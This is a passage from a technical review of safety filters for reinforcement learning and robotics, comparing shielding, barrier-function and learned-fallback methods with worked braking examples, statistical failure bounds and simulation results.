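Two theorems relate these sets. The first is that whenever shielding leaves the task policy alone, the gatekeeper algorithm does too, because the one switching time that shielding checks is among those that the gatekeeper algorithm tries. The second covers states where a backup barrier function leaves the action unchanged and would also do so in all nearby recoverable states. From these states, the task policy can run for a short time without leaving the recoverable set, so the gatekeeper algorithm accepts it too. The second theorem does not extend to states at the edge of the region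 where the barrier function leaves the action unchanged, since the function might start to intervene a moment later.

The simulations then measured how much the rules differ. In the reach-avoid task, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The fallback steered the robot into a pocket in the side wall. In the highway task, a car drove in a clear lane with another vehicle in the lane beside it. The fallback moved the car to an empty lane beyond that vehicle.

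| Task | Filter | Task policy unchanged | Goal reached | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | Gatekeeper algorithm | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Reach-avoid | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms |
| Reach-avoid | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms |
| Highway | Gatekeeper algorithm | 100% | yes | 3.63 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 ms |
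| Highway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 ms |

In the hallway, shielding and the barrier function sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With the gatekeeper algorithm, the robot hid in the pocket once, let the obstacle pass and drove on to the goal. On the highway, shielding and the barrier function made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear. When Kim and colleagues simulated the different switching times in parallel, the gatekeeper algorithm's computing time in the hallway fell to 1.30 milliseconds.

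The percentages are weaker evidence than the theorems, which hold whenever their assumptions do. Each percentage is an average over five simulated trials per task, with the robot starting from random conditions. Panagou co-invented the gatekeeper algorithm and co-wrote the comparison. In both tasks, switching to the fallback early is dangerous or unnecessary and switching later is safe, which is the situation the algorithm was made for. Gatekeeper would have no advantage over shielding in front of a plain wall, because waiting never makes it easier to stop. The measure also counts a slight correction by the barrier function as an intervention, the same as a complete takeover.

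The fallbacks were simple hand-designed controllers, and the simulated paths included no adversary. With a search horizon of 10 seconds and a fallback lasting 12, the monitor in the hallway had to predict the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. If the obstacle could change speed at any moment, a robust check would have to allow for every position it might reach in that time, and few of the late switching times would pass.

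## What can be proved or tested about a learned fallback

Calling a learned fallback "provably safe" can mean three things. The mathematical claim is that the exact solution of the robust safety recursion keeps the system safe under every model in the family. The network claim is that the trained network acts as that solution would. The model claim is that the real system behaves like some model in the family.

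Each claim needs different evidence. For the vehicle in front of the wall, the formula $d \ge v(v+1)/2$ settles the mathematical claim. But a network that learned to brake might still coast at distance 6 and speed 3, because training rarely visited that state. The formula can't rule this out, so someone has to analyse or test the network itself. On ice with $a = 0.5$, the vehicle needs 10.5 units instead of 6 to stop from speed 3, so even a perfect fallback would hit the wall from distance 6. Only measurements of real brakes on real roads can show whether that might happen.

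### Certifying the recoverable set instead of the network

A monitor that simulates the fallback removes the need to prove most of the claim about the network. The simulation shows whether this network returns the system from its current state to a safe one, so it doesn't matter how far the network is from the best policy.

Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, built the RLBUS algorithm on this idea. The designer supplies a few simple fallbacks, each with a home set that the system provably never leaves under that fallback. A neural network is an additional fallback that hands over to a simple one when the system reaches the simple one's home set. At each step, a backup barrier function simulates all the fallbacks, and the state counts as recoverable if at least one succeeds. A network with random weights therefore doesn't shrink the recoverable set, though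 it adds little or nothing to it. The network's reward is the smallest margin along its simulated path, so training tends to enlarge the set.

RLBUS was tested on a simulated pendulum with two hand-designed fallbacks, one for balancing it upright and one for holding it horizontal. The task policy earned the most reward for holding the pendulum 46 degrees from upright, which was outside both fallbacks' recoverable sets. After 100 episodes, the learned fallback's recoverable set had grown to include that position, and the task policy earned more than it did with the two hand-designed fallbacks alone. Training without a filter caused several safety violations, and training with RLBUS caused none. However, the pendulum has only two state variables.

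*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to ten. Engineers certify only a small home set, where a linear controller holds the system near a steady condition. Reinforcement learning trains an uncertified fallback network to bring the system there. The task policy then trains with the barrier function as its last layer, which replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that passes. The theorem guarantees safety for any task policy if the system starts in a recoverable state and its dynamics are known and deterministic.

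In the first test, a simulated vehicle followed a winding path that repeatedly left its permitted lane. In the second, a simulated quadrotor flew a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. The table compares the learned fallback with a hand-designed one in the same filter.

| Measure | Hand-designed fallback | Learned fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: size of the recoverable set | 0.23 | 0.33 |
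| Vehicle: typical sideways error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor: recoverable share of the states that matter for the task | 60% | 84% |
| Quadrotor: the same share near the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor: typical position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |

Both versions stayed safe in all 10,000 episodes of each test, so the better network improved only performance. The safety came from the check, since the trained quadrotor policy had no safe episodes without the last layer. With a longer horizon, the vehicle's recoverable set covered 98% of the safe set that a grid computation found, measured on a slice at one speed. There is no such comparison for the quadrotor because a grid over ten variables would be too large.

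These two methods leave the model claim untouched. Each assumes a single known model, and neither paper reports a test on hardware.

There is also a gap between the moments that a simulation checks. Rabiee and Safari close it with a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast one quantity can change with another. If the checks are $T_s$ seconds apart, the state changes by at most $\ell_\phi$ per second, and the margin changes by at most $\ell_s$ per unit of state, then the margin between two checks can fall below the nearer one by at most

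$$\epsilon_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\, T_s\, \ell_\phi\, \ell_s.$$

Suppose a car travels at up to 10 metres per second, its margin is its distance from a wall, and the checks are 0.1 seconds apart. If we count only the car's change of position, the filter must keep the margin at half a metre or more at every check.

### Proofs about the controller itself

The home set still needs a proof of its own, which is much easier for a simple controller than for a network. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, give one for a linear controller near a point of rest. At each step, the controller shrinks any deviation to at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its size. Disturbances and the error of the linear approximation then add at most $\Delta(r)$, as long as the deviation is no larger than $r$. A ball of radius $r$ is therefore a home set if it lies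 in the allowed set and

$$\alpha r + \Delta(r) \le r.$$

For example, let $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\Delta(r) = 0.005 + 0.5\,r^2$, where the constant term comes from the disturbances. The condition holds for radii between 0.027 and 0.37. A single disturbance could push the system out of a smaller ball, and the linear approximation is too inaccurate in a larger one. The designer would choose the largest ball that fits.

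With a Lipschitz constant, tests of single states can also prove that a whole region is safe. Suppose the fallback's worst margin changes by at most 5 times the largest change in any state variable. If a tested state has a margin of 0.5, then every state within 0.1 of it in each variable is safe too. If the variables range from 0 to 1, five test values per variable cover the whole region. Two variables need 25 tests, but the 36 variables of a Go2 need about $10^{25}$. The constant also grows with the length of the manoeuvre. If a small difference between states can grow by 10% per step, it can become almost 14,000 times as large in 100 steps.

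Formal verification treats the policy and the dynamics as a set of constraints and uses a solver to search for a starting state that leads to failure. If the solver proves that none exists, the result covers every starting state in the region searched. This is easier for simple policies, such as decision trees, than for large networks, but the search still becomes harder with every step of the horizon. Bastani and colleagues measured this for a policy that balanced a pole on a cart, taken from earlier work on verifiable reinforcement learning. Verifying 25 steps took about 24 minutes. Between 10 and 20 steps, the time grew a hundredfold, and at that rate 200 steps would take more than $10^{30}$ years. Faster methods replace the dynamics with simpler upper and lower bounds, but these are often too far apart to prove that a safe policy is safe.

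### How much a clean record proves

Where no proof is feasible, engineers can run the fallback many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in $N$ trials is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

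| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

The filter by Oh and colleagues kept a simulated quadruped safe in all 50 trials, but its failure rate could still be nearly 6%. The 10,000 clean episodes in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* came from ten separately trained policies with 1,000 episodes each, so the tests alone bound any one policy's failure rate at 0.3%. Showing a failure rate of one in a million on hardware is rarely practical, because three million runs of 25 seconds would take one robot almost two and a half years of continuous running.

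The bound also holds only if the policy stays the same throughout the test. If engineers retrain it after a failure, they have to restart the trial count from zero. A single failure in $N$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/N$.

The $3/N$ bound applies only to the distribution that generated the trials. Suppose a drone receives 20 pushes in each run, each equally likely to come from the left or the right, and the fallback fails only if all 20 come from the left. This happens about once in a million runs, so 1,000 random trials will almost certainly show no failures. Yet a steady wind from the left would make the fallback fail every time. Engineers can train an adversary to search for such cases, and any failure it causes proves that the fallback is unsafe for the family of disturbances being tested. If it causes none, there is no formula like $3/N$ for how strong that evidence is.

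### Sampling while the system runs

Bastani and colleagues apply the same calculation at every step of operation, in a method called statistical model predictive shielding. The monitor draws $K$ random disturbance sequences and runs the usual shielding simulation for each, with up to 100 steps of the fallback. It lets the task policy act only if all $K$ simulations succeed. If the fallback's true chance of failing is at least $\epsilon$, all $K$ simulations succeed with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^K$. The monitor chooses $K$ to keep this bound at or below a second limit, $\delta$.

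Li and Bastani's tubes give a similar guarantee for each step but need far more simulations, because the method estimates a whole region before checking it. The table gives times for the cart and pole, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ set to the same value.

| $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ | Simulations per step | Time per step | Estimated time with tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.15 s | 12 s |
| 5% | 59 | 0.39 s | 57 s |
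| 1% | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958 s |

The method is slow for a machine that must react many times per second, and a 5% risk at every step is a weak guarantee. Bastani and colleagues prove a stronger result for an unlimited horizon by shrinking $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ over time, so the total risk stays at 5%. But the 100th step would then need about 4 million simulations. They expect practical systems to keep $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ constant and accept a per-step guarantee.

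Their experiments used 59 simulations per step and tested the shielded policies on a cart and pole and on a simulated bicycle, each with four state variables. The policies stayed safe in all 100 runs of every test, including those that enlarged the bicycle's obstacles from a radius of 0.05 to 0.2 and those that ran the cart and pole for 1,000 steps instead of the 200 used in training. Safety sometimes came at the expense of the task. In about half the runs of the original bicycle test, the bicycle stopped and made no further progress, and with the larger obstacles it hardly moved at all.

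The proof assumes that the disturbance is bounded and that the monitor can sample from its distribution. The modified tests added Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover them and their perfect record is experimental evidence. Bastani and colleagues say the samples can also come from a learned model of uncertain dynamics, such as a Gaussian process.

### Noticing that the real system is outside the family

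A system can sometimes detect that no model in the family fits by comparing predictions with measurements. If the vehicle brakes at speed 3, its speed one step later should be 2 or 1. If the measured speed is 2.5, none of the models fits, and either the road or the sensor is not what the designer assumed. When disturbances are bounded, the system checks whether the measured state lies in the region that the bound allows.

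Such a warning may come too late. If the vehicle starts braking on ice at distance 6 and speed 3, the first mismatch appears at distance 3 and speed 2.5, when the vehicle needs 7.5 units to stop and has only 3 left. A short brake test while there was still plenty of room would have revealed the mismatch in time. But a test covers only the conditions so far, and the ice may begin further on.

For some robots, no one can write down the family. A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets would need equations for the bag, the sweets and how they slide. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replace the equations with a world model, a neural network trained on recordings of the robot. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state for a given action.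 A second network learns from labelled images which latent states are failures, and its output serves as the margin. An algorithm then builds a latent safety filter by learning the discounted safety value and a fallback from the world model's predictions, without further accidents on the real robot.

The first test used a simulated car for which the exact solution was known. Working from images, the monitor wrongly marked 0.3% of all states as safe. Of 250 starting states from which the exact solution would have kept the car safe, the fallback kept it safe from 240, compared with 246 for a fallback that learned from the true state. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The filter cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one recording, the safety value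 turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure network gave no alarm until they lay flat at step 28.

In the hardware test, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. With a task policy that gripped the bag at the wrong end, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. With a good task policy, the filter did not interfere. The filter helped, but a fallback that still fails in about a quarter of runs is far from a guarantee of safety. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfect solution would be safe only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the failure network.

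### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

Gaps in those data can make the filter too cautious or not cautious enough. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without any right turns, the filter wrongly marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the opposite error, which is more dangerous. Their training data contained no examples of a car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the car drove into that region, the world model predicted that it would reappear somewhere safe.

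Their method, UNISafe, therefore counts unfamiliar situations as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution $\hat f_k$, and measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k).$$

Here $K$ is the number of networks, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all networks predict the same wide distribution, the outcome is noisy but familiar, and $u$ is 0. If each makes a different narrow prediction, $u$ is large, which suggests that the training data did not cover the situation. UNISafe then replaces the margin $\ell(z)$ of a latent state $z$ with

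$$\min\{\, \ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u) \,\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The margin turns negative when the state is a known failure or when $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. Because the safety recursion works with the new margin, the filter intervenes before an unfamiliar situation becomes unavoidable, and the fallback learns to steer back to familiar ones.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which calibrates a limit on data not used in training. The score of each recording in this calibration set is a high percentile of its values of $u$. With $N$ recordings and an accepted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$-th smallest score. For 99 recordings and $\alpha = 5\%$, that is the 95th smallest. A new recording from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the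 ranking, so its score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%.

This guarantee limits only false alarms. It does not bound how often an unfamiliar situation is mistaken for a familiar one, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations. The networks may also share an error, as in any ensemble trained on the same data.

The first of three vision-based tasks again used a simulated car, with 1,000 training runs that never entered the forbidden region. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 cut accuracy on safe states to 85%.

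In the second task, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions. The method in the last row uses the total variance of the predictions instead of $u$, so noise also makes it more cautious.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
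| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut the failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but it intervened five times as often.

In the third task, a real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 recordings, of which only 90 showed failures. They then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer of these ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with the plain filter. Seo and colleagues stress that UNISafe has no guarantee for the system as a whole, and that it assumes a familiar, safe starting state and no visual distractions.

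### Wrong readings and incomplete rules

A robust dynamics model accounts for errors in predicting how the system moves, but a fallback also depends on measuring the system's current state accurately. If the vehicle's speed sensor reads 2 when the true speed is 3, the monitor reserves 3 units of stopping distance when the vehicle needs 6. Including every possible brake strength in the model family wouldn't help, because the check would still start from the wrong speed.

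If the sensor errors have a known limit, the monitor can require the check to pass for every state that fits the reading. Suppose the distance and speed readings may each be off by 1. If they show distance 9 and speed 3, the vehicle may really be at distance 8 and speed 4, where weak brakes need 10 units to stop. The monitor should therefore have made it brake earlier, even though the reading leaves 3 units to spare. A frozen sensor breaks any such limit. The system can detect this if the readings contradict each other, for instance if the distance stays constant while the speed is 3. If both sensors freeze at values that describe a parked vehicle, the readings agree with each other and with the model, and only an independent sensor can reveal the fault.

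A filter that uses camera images may also face scenes that look different from its training data. Nakamura and colleagues tested their Skittles filter with bags of other colours and a black tablecloth, and report that it still worked. They replayed one known unsafe movement, so the result covers only a narrow range of situations.

Safety rules can also be incomplete, and even a correct proof doesn't cover failures that the rules omit. In the quadrotor test of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the only safety rule was to stay below 3 metres, so a quadrotor that crashed into the floor would have counted as safe. Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe only partly substitutes for a list of failures. When Seo and colleagues trained their block-pulling filter on successful runs alone, so that every failure was simply unfamiliar to it, 28% of runs failed instead of 20%.

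## What caution costs in performance and how to reduce the cost

A safety filter costs performance whenever it stops a task policy that would have done no harm. How often this happens depends partly on the model family. For the vehicle in front of the wall, adding weaker brakes to the family increases the room it needs to stop from speed 3:

| Weakest brakes in the family | Room needed from speed 3 |
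|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.25 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 | 46.5 |

On a road 40 units long, the last family rules out speed 3 altogether. If the brakes may fail completely, only a parked vehicle is safe. If the family also includes a slope that accelerates the vehicle more than the brakes slow it, even a parked vehicle may roll into the wall. The safe set is then empty, so the inductive argument behind the monitor has no starting state.

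### Three sources of lost performance

Performance also suffers if the fallback is worse than it could be, or if the monitor intervenes before it has to. For the vehicle, these losses add together. Suppose the road is dry, so the true brake strength is 2, and the monitor must decide whether to let the vehicle coast for one more step at speed 3.

| Design | Shortest distance at which the vehicle may coast |
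|---|---|
| Exact model, prompt fallback, exact check | 7 |
| The family also includes $a = 1$ | 9 |
| The fallback also coasts for one step before it brakes | 12 |
| The monitor also demands 2 units to spare | 14 |

Measuring the road could recover the first 2 units, a better fallback the next 3, and a more exact check the last 2. Training the fallback more would not recover the units lost to the family or the monitor, so it helps to find out which source causes the largest loss.

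The choice of monitor alone can greatly change how often a filter overrides the task policy. When Kim and colleagues tested three filters with the same fallback in a hallway, the share of time in which the task policy acted unchanged ranged from 28.8% to 87.5%. A weak fallback can reduce performance even more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) reports a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The fallback was a linear controller that worked only near one upright posture, and its home set was small. The filter intervened at all 1,000 steps, and the robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward.

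### Braking or swerving

Too much caution can even make a system less safe. Suppose a car's fallback policy can either brake or swerve to avoid an obstacle. Braking succeeds with probability 0.90 on any road. Swerving succeeds with probability 0.99 if the grip is good and 0.50 if it is bad. Under the worst-case rule, the car brakes because 0.90 is better than 0.50, even when the grip is good and swerving would be safer.

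If the grip is good with probability $p$, swerving succeeds with an average probability of

$$0.99\,p + 0.50\,(1-p) = 0.50 + 0.49\,p.$$

For $p = 0.9$, swerving succeeds with probability 0.941. In 1,000 emergencies, the car would fail 59 times if it always swerved and 100 times if it always braked. The two manoeuvres are equally likely to succeed when $p = 0.40/0.49 \approx 0.816$.

The case for the average is that it prevents more accidents and takes account of how likely each condition is. A designer who follows the worst-case rule would choose braking even if bad grip occurred in one emergency in a million, and would accept about 90 extra failures per 1,000 emergencies to guard against it. The worst-case choice also depends heavily on which models the designer happened to include. If the family did not include the bad road, a designer following the same rule would choose swerving.

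One reason to plan for the worst case is that it requires no estimate of $p$, which may be wrong or change with the season. Failures from bad grip also tend to happen at the same time. On an icy morning, every car in a fleet faces icy roads, so swerving fails in half of that day's emergencies and braking in only a tenth. An operator that could not survive such a day has reason to choose braking, even if swerving causes fewer accidents over the year. Past frequencies are also a poor guide if an opponent can choose the conditions.

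Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well anyone knows $p$. A designer can also apply the worst-case rule to $p$. If $p$ is certain to lie between 0.85 and 0.95, swerving succeeds with an average probability of at least 0.917, so it beats braking throughout the range. If $p$ could be as low as 0.75, that minimum drops to 0.868, and braking is the better choice under this rule.

### Rules between the worst case and the average

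Several rules lie between these two. Let $J(\pi,m)$ be the probability that fallback $\pi$ succeeds under model $m$, and suppose the designer knows how likely each model is.

A percentile criterion sets aside a share $\alpha$ of the models, the worst ones, and maximises the score that the fallback reaches in all the others. Formally, it maximises the largest $y$ for which $J(\pi,m) \ge y$ holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst share $\alpha$. The name soft robustness covers several formulas, and a simple one is a weighted sum of the worst case and the average,

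$$\lambda \min_m J(\pi,m) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_m J(\pi,m).$$

With $p = 0.9$, braking scores 0.90 under every rule. Swerving scores as follows:

| Rule | Score of swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.50 | brake |
| Percentile, $\alpha = 5\%$ | 0.50 | brake |
| Percentile, $\alpha = 20\%$ | 0.99 | swerve |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 20\%$ | 0.745 | brake |
| Soft robustness, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.72 | brake |
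| Average | 0.941 | swerve |

With $\alpha = 20\%$, the percentile criterion ignores bad roads completely, so it would choose swerving even if swerving always failed on them. CVaR instead averages over the worst 20% of cases, half with bad grip and half with good, which gives swerving a value of $(0.50 + 0.99)/2 = 0.745$. CVaR switches to swerving only if $\alpha$ exceeds 54%. The weighted sum chooses braking if the weight on the worst case is more than 9.3%.

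The designer has to choose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the physics of the car doesn't determine the right values. Oh and colleagues also point out that methods based on CVaR, like those that limit the expected cost, still permit failures in individual runs.

All of these rules choose one manoeuvre for every road. If the car could measure the grip first, it could swerve on good roads and brake on bad ones. It would then succeed with probability $0.9 \cdot 0.99 + 0.1 \cdot 0.90 = 0.981$ and fail only 19 times in 1,000 emergencies. Its success rate on bad roads would still be 0.90, so it would lose nothing in the worst case.

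### Narrowing the family with data

Measurements can also narrow the family of models while the system is running. The designer starts with a wide family, removes the models that do not fit the data, and recomputes the safe set. As long as the family only shrinks, the new safe set contains the old one, so a system that was safe before the update is still safe after it. Akametalu and colleagues developed a method of this kind, which Oh and colleagues describe. It treats the unknown part of the dynamics as a disturbance, learns it with a Gaussian process (a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty), and relaxes the safety constraints accordingly.

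Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, train the fallback on such a learned family. Their model predicts the next state as $\mu(s,u)$ with an uncertainty $\sigma(s,u)$, and the family contains every function of the form

$$f(s,u) = \mu(s,u) + \beta\, \sigma(s,u)\, \eta(s,u), \qquad -1 \le \eta(s,u) \le 1,$$

where $\beta$ sets the width of the band. Curi and colleagues call $\eta$ a hallucinated input, because an imaginary player controls it as if it were a second set of commands. Finding a good fallback is then ordinary robust reinforcement learning, with the expected cost of unsafe states as the score and $\eta$ as the adversary's choice.

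For the vehicle, suppose the model predicts that braking reduces the speed by 1.5, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\beta = 2$. The true reduction then lies between 1 and 2, and the vehicle may need up to 6 units to stop from speed 3. If more data reduce $\sigma$ to 0.05, the range narrows to 1.4 to 1.6 and the vehicle needs at most 4.8 units.

During operation, the filter looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal among those that keep the worst-case expected cost of following the fallback afterwards below a threshold. If that cost is already above the threshold in the current state, the fallback takes over. A lower threshold makes the system safer but the filter more conservative.

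Curi and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations of 100 episodes each, using an ensemble of five neural networks as the model. In the first, an aircraft's pitch angle started at −0.2 radians and had to stay at or below 0. Only their filter avoided every violation, and it performed comparably to the other methods. In the second, the running Half Cheetah had to keep its average speed below 2. A planning method called Safe-CEM also avoided all violations in this test but earned less reward. Unlike the aircraft, the cheetah needs no trained fallback because it can slow down by doing nothing. The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics lie within the band for all states and actions at once, but the disagreement among five networks is only a rough guide to how wide that band should be.

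### Shielding with a Gaussian process

Goodall starts with a linear controller as the fallback, which steers the system towards a point of rest and whose home set is already certified. Gaussian processes are used to learn the dynamics. Like Li and Bastani's monitor, Goodall's tests a tube around the predicted path, but it computes the tube with formulas instead of random simulations. It starts from the measured state and the known size of the sensor noise, and predicts each later state as a bell-shaped distribution. An ellipsoid around each distribution's mean replaces the box, and the accepted risk determines how many standard deviations the ellipsoid extends.

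The ellipsoids reflect both the disturbances and the lack of data, so they shrink as the Gaussian processes are trained on more data. The task policy trains inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage. If a simulated run becomes unsafe, the algorithm ends it and gives no further reward, so the policy does not learn to depend on actions the filter would block.

The formulas help most when the accepted risk is small. The sampling method of Bastani and colleagues would need about 1.15 million simulations at each step for an accepted risk of 0.001% per step with the same confidence. In Goodall's method, lowering the accepted risk from 1% to 0.001% only widens the ellipsoids from 2.3 to 4.3 standard deviations. The risks still add up across steps, so on Hopper a risk of 0.01% at each of 1,000 steps guarantees only a 90% probability of safety.

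The table shows average returns over five runs for four of the ten test tasks. The figures in brackets are the shares of safe runs at the end of training, which were 100% for both shields. CPO, like PPO-Lag, limits only the expected cost of failures.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Model predictive shielding | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
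| Car that has to climb a hill | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 | −1.8 | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Fourth obstacle course | 15.5 | −1.1 | 8.6 (92.4%) | 33.4 (0%) |

On the cart and pole, CPO earned five times as much reward as the Gaussian-process shield but failed in 2% of runs, so avoiding those failures meant giving up most of the reward. On the other three tasks, the shield earned more than CPO. Model predictive shielding had an advantage in all of them because it received the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances or sensor noise.

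### Learning the filter and the model together

The Gaussian-process shield still needs a hand-designed fallback with a certified home set. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, do without either. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data. Like UNISafe, it treats situations in which the learned model is uncertain as failures, but it then collects new data near them and gradually makes them familiar. Training repeats three steps:

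1. An ensemble of networks learns the dynamics from all the data so far.
2. A filter network trains entirely inside this model until it passes a test there.
3. The task policy trains with the filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment, which produces more data for the first step.

In each state, the filter network divides the possible actions into permitted and forbidden ones, and the filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one rather than taking over with a manoeuvre of its own. If the action is a single force between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), the network outputs one number between −1 and 1. Its sign gives the safer direction and its size gives the strictness. An output of 0.75 permits only forces of at least 0.5, while 0.1 permits everything from −0.8 upwards.

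The filter network earns 1 point for every step in which the state is safe and the model is certain. Leaving this region ends the run with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 points for $\gamma = 0.99$. A small extra penalty for strictness keeps the network from forbidding almost everything. When Eisele and colleagues removed the strictness penalty, the filter still worked, but the task policy performed worse.

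Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the first, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal far outside the initial data. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once during training and achieved the best control performance of the safe methods, as the region in which the model was certain gradually grew to include the goal. In the second task, which used a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, Dyna-SAuR performed about as well as PPO-Lag. In both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, though an algorithm with no regard for safety earned more reward. The walker's performance soon stopped improving, and the researchers suggest that the method does not yet expand the known region efficiently in high-dimensional systems.

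### The danger of narrowing too soon

All of these methods become less cautious as the model becomes more certain, which is dangerous when the model is wrong. Suppose the vehicle has braked many times on a dry road, and the monitor has narrowed its range for brake strength to between 1.4 and 1.6. It calculates that stopping from speed 3 takes 4.8 units, so it lets the task policy continue until the vehicle is at distance 5 with that speed. If the road ahead is wet and the true strength is 1, the vehicle needs 6 units. As in the earlier example with ice, by the time a measurement contradicts the model, returning to the wide family no longer helps.

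The filter makes such gaps in the data likely because it keeps the system away from the edge of the safe set, so the data include few of the violent manoeuvres that the fallback would have to perform there. Repeated updates also raise the chance of excluding the true model. If each of ten updates has an independent 5% chance of excluding it, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. The confidence level therefore has to cover all updates together.

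Goodall reports temporary safety violations early in training, when the Gaussian processes were not yet well calibrated. The perfect safety record applies only to the end of training. A more careful design would keep a physics-based lower limit on braking force and narrow the family only for conditions the system has measured. This would sacrifice some performance on dry roads to keep the system safe the first time it drives on a wet road.

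### Recovery manoeuvres that serve the task

Even with a well-chosen family, a fallback that ignores the task can waste time. A robot that meets an obstacle might stop and back away when it could have steered around it just as safely. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner that looks for the safe recovery actions that make the most short-term progress and lead to the highest expected reward afterwards. The task policy also learns from the planner's choices, so it needs less correction over time.

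In Goodall's tests, replacing ordinary shielding with dynamic shielding raised the average return from −1.8 to 20.2 on the second obstacle course and from −1.1 to 11.3 on the fourth. On the cart and pole with a target speed, the return rose from 43.2 to 65.1, while on the hill-climbing car it fell slightly, from 85.1 to 81.2. The results varied widely between runs, but both methods were safe in every task.

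### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

A task policy that trains without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks. Oh and colleagues prove that training with the filter in place can eliminate the resulting performance loss if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone, as the least-restrictive filter does when its values are exact. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the task policy learns from the results of the corrected actions and needs no information about the filter itself.

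Under these conditions, the system stays safe throughout training. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one. If the policy it finds comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, that policy also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward any safe policy could achieve, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

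The main step of the proof is that a perfect filter leaves any safe policy unchanged and makes any other policy behave like some safe policy. The best filtered policy and the best safe policy must therefore earn the same reward.

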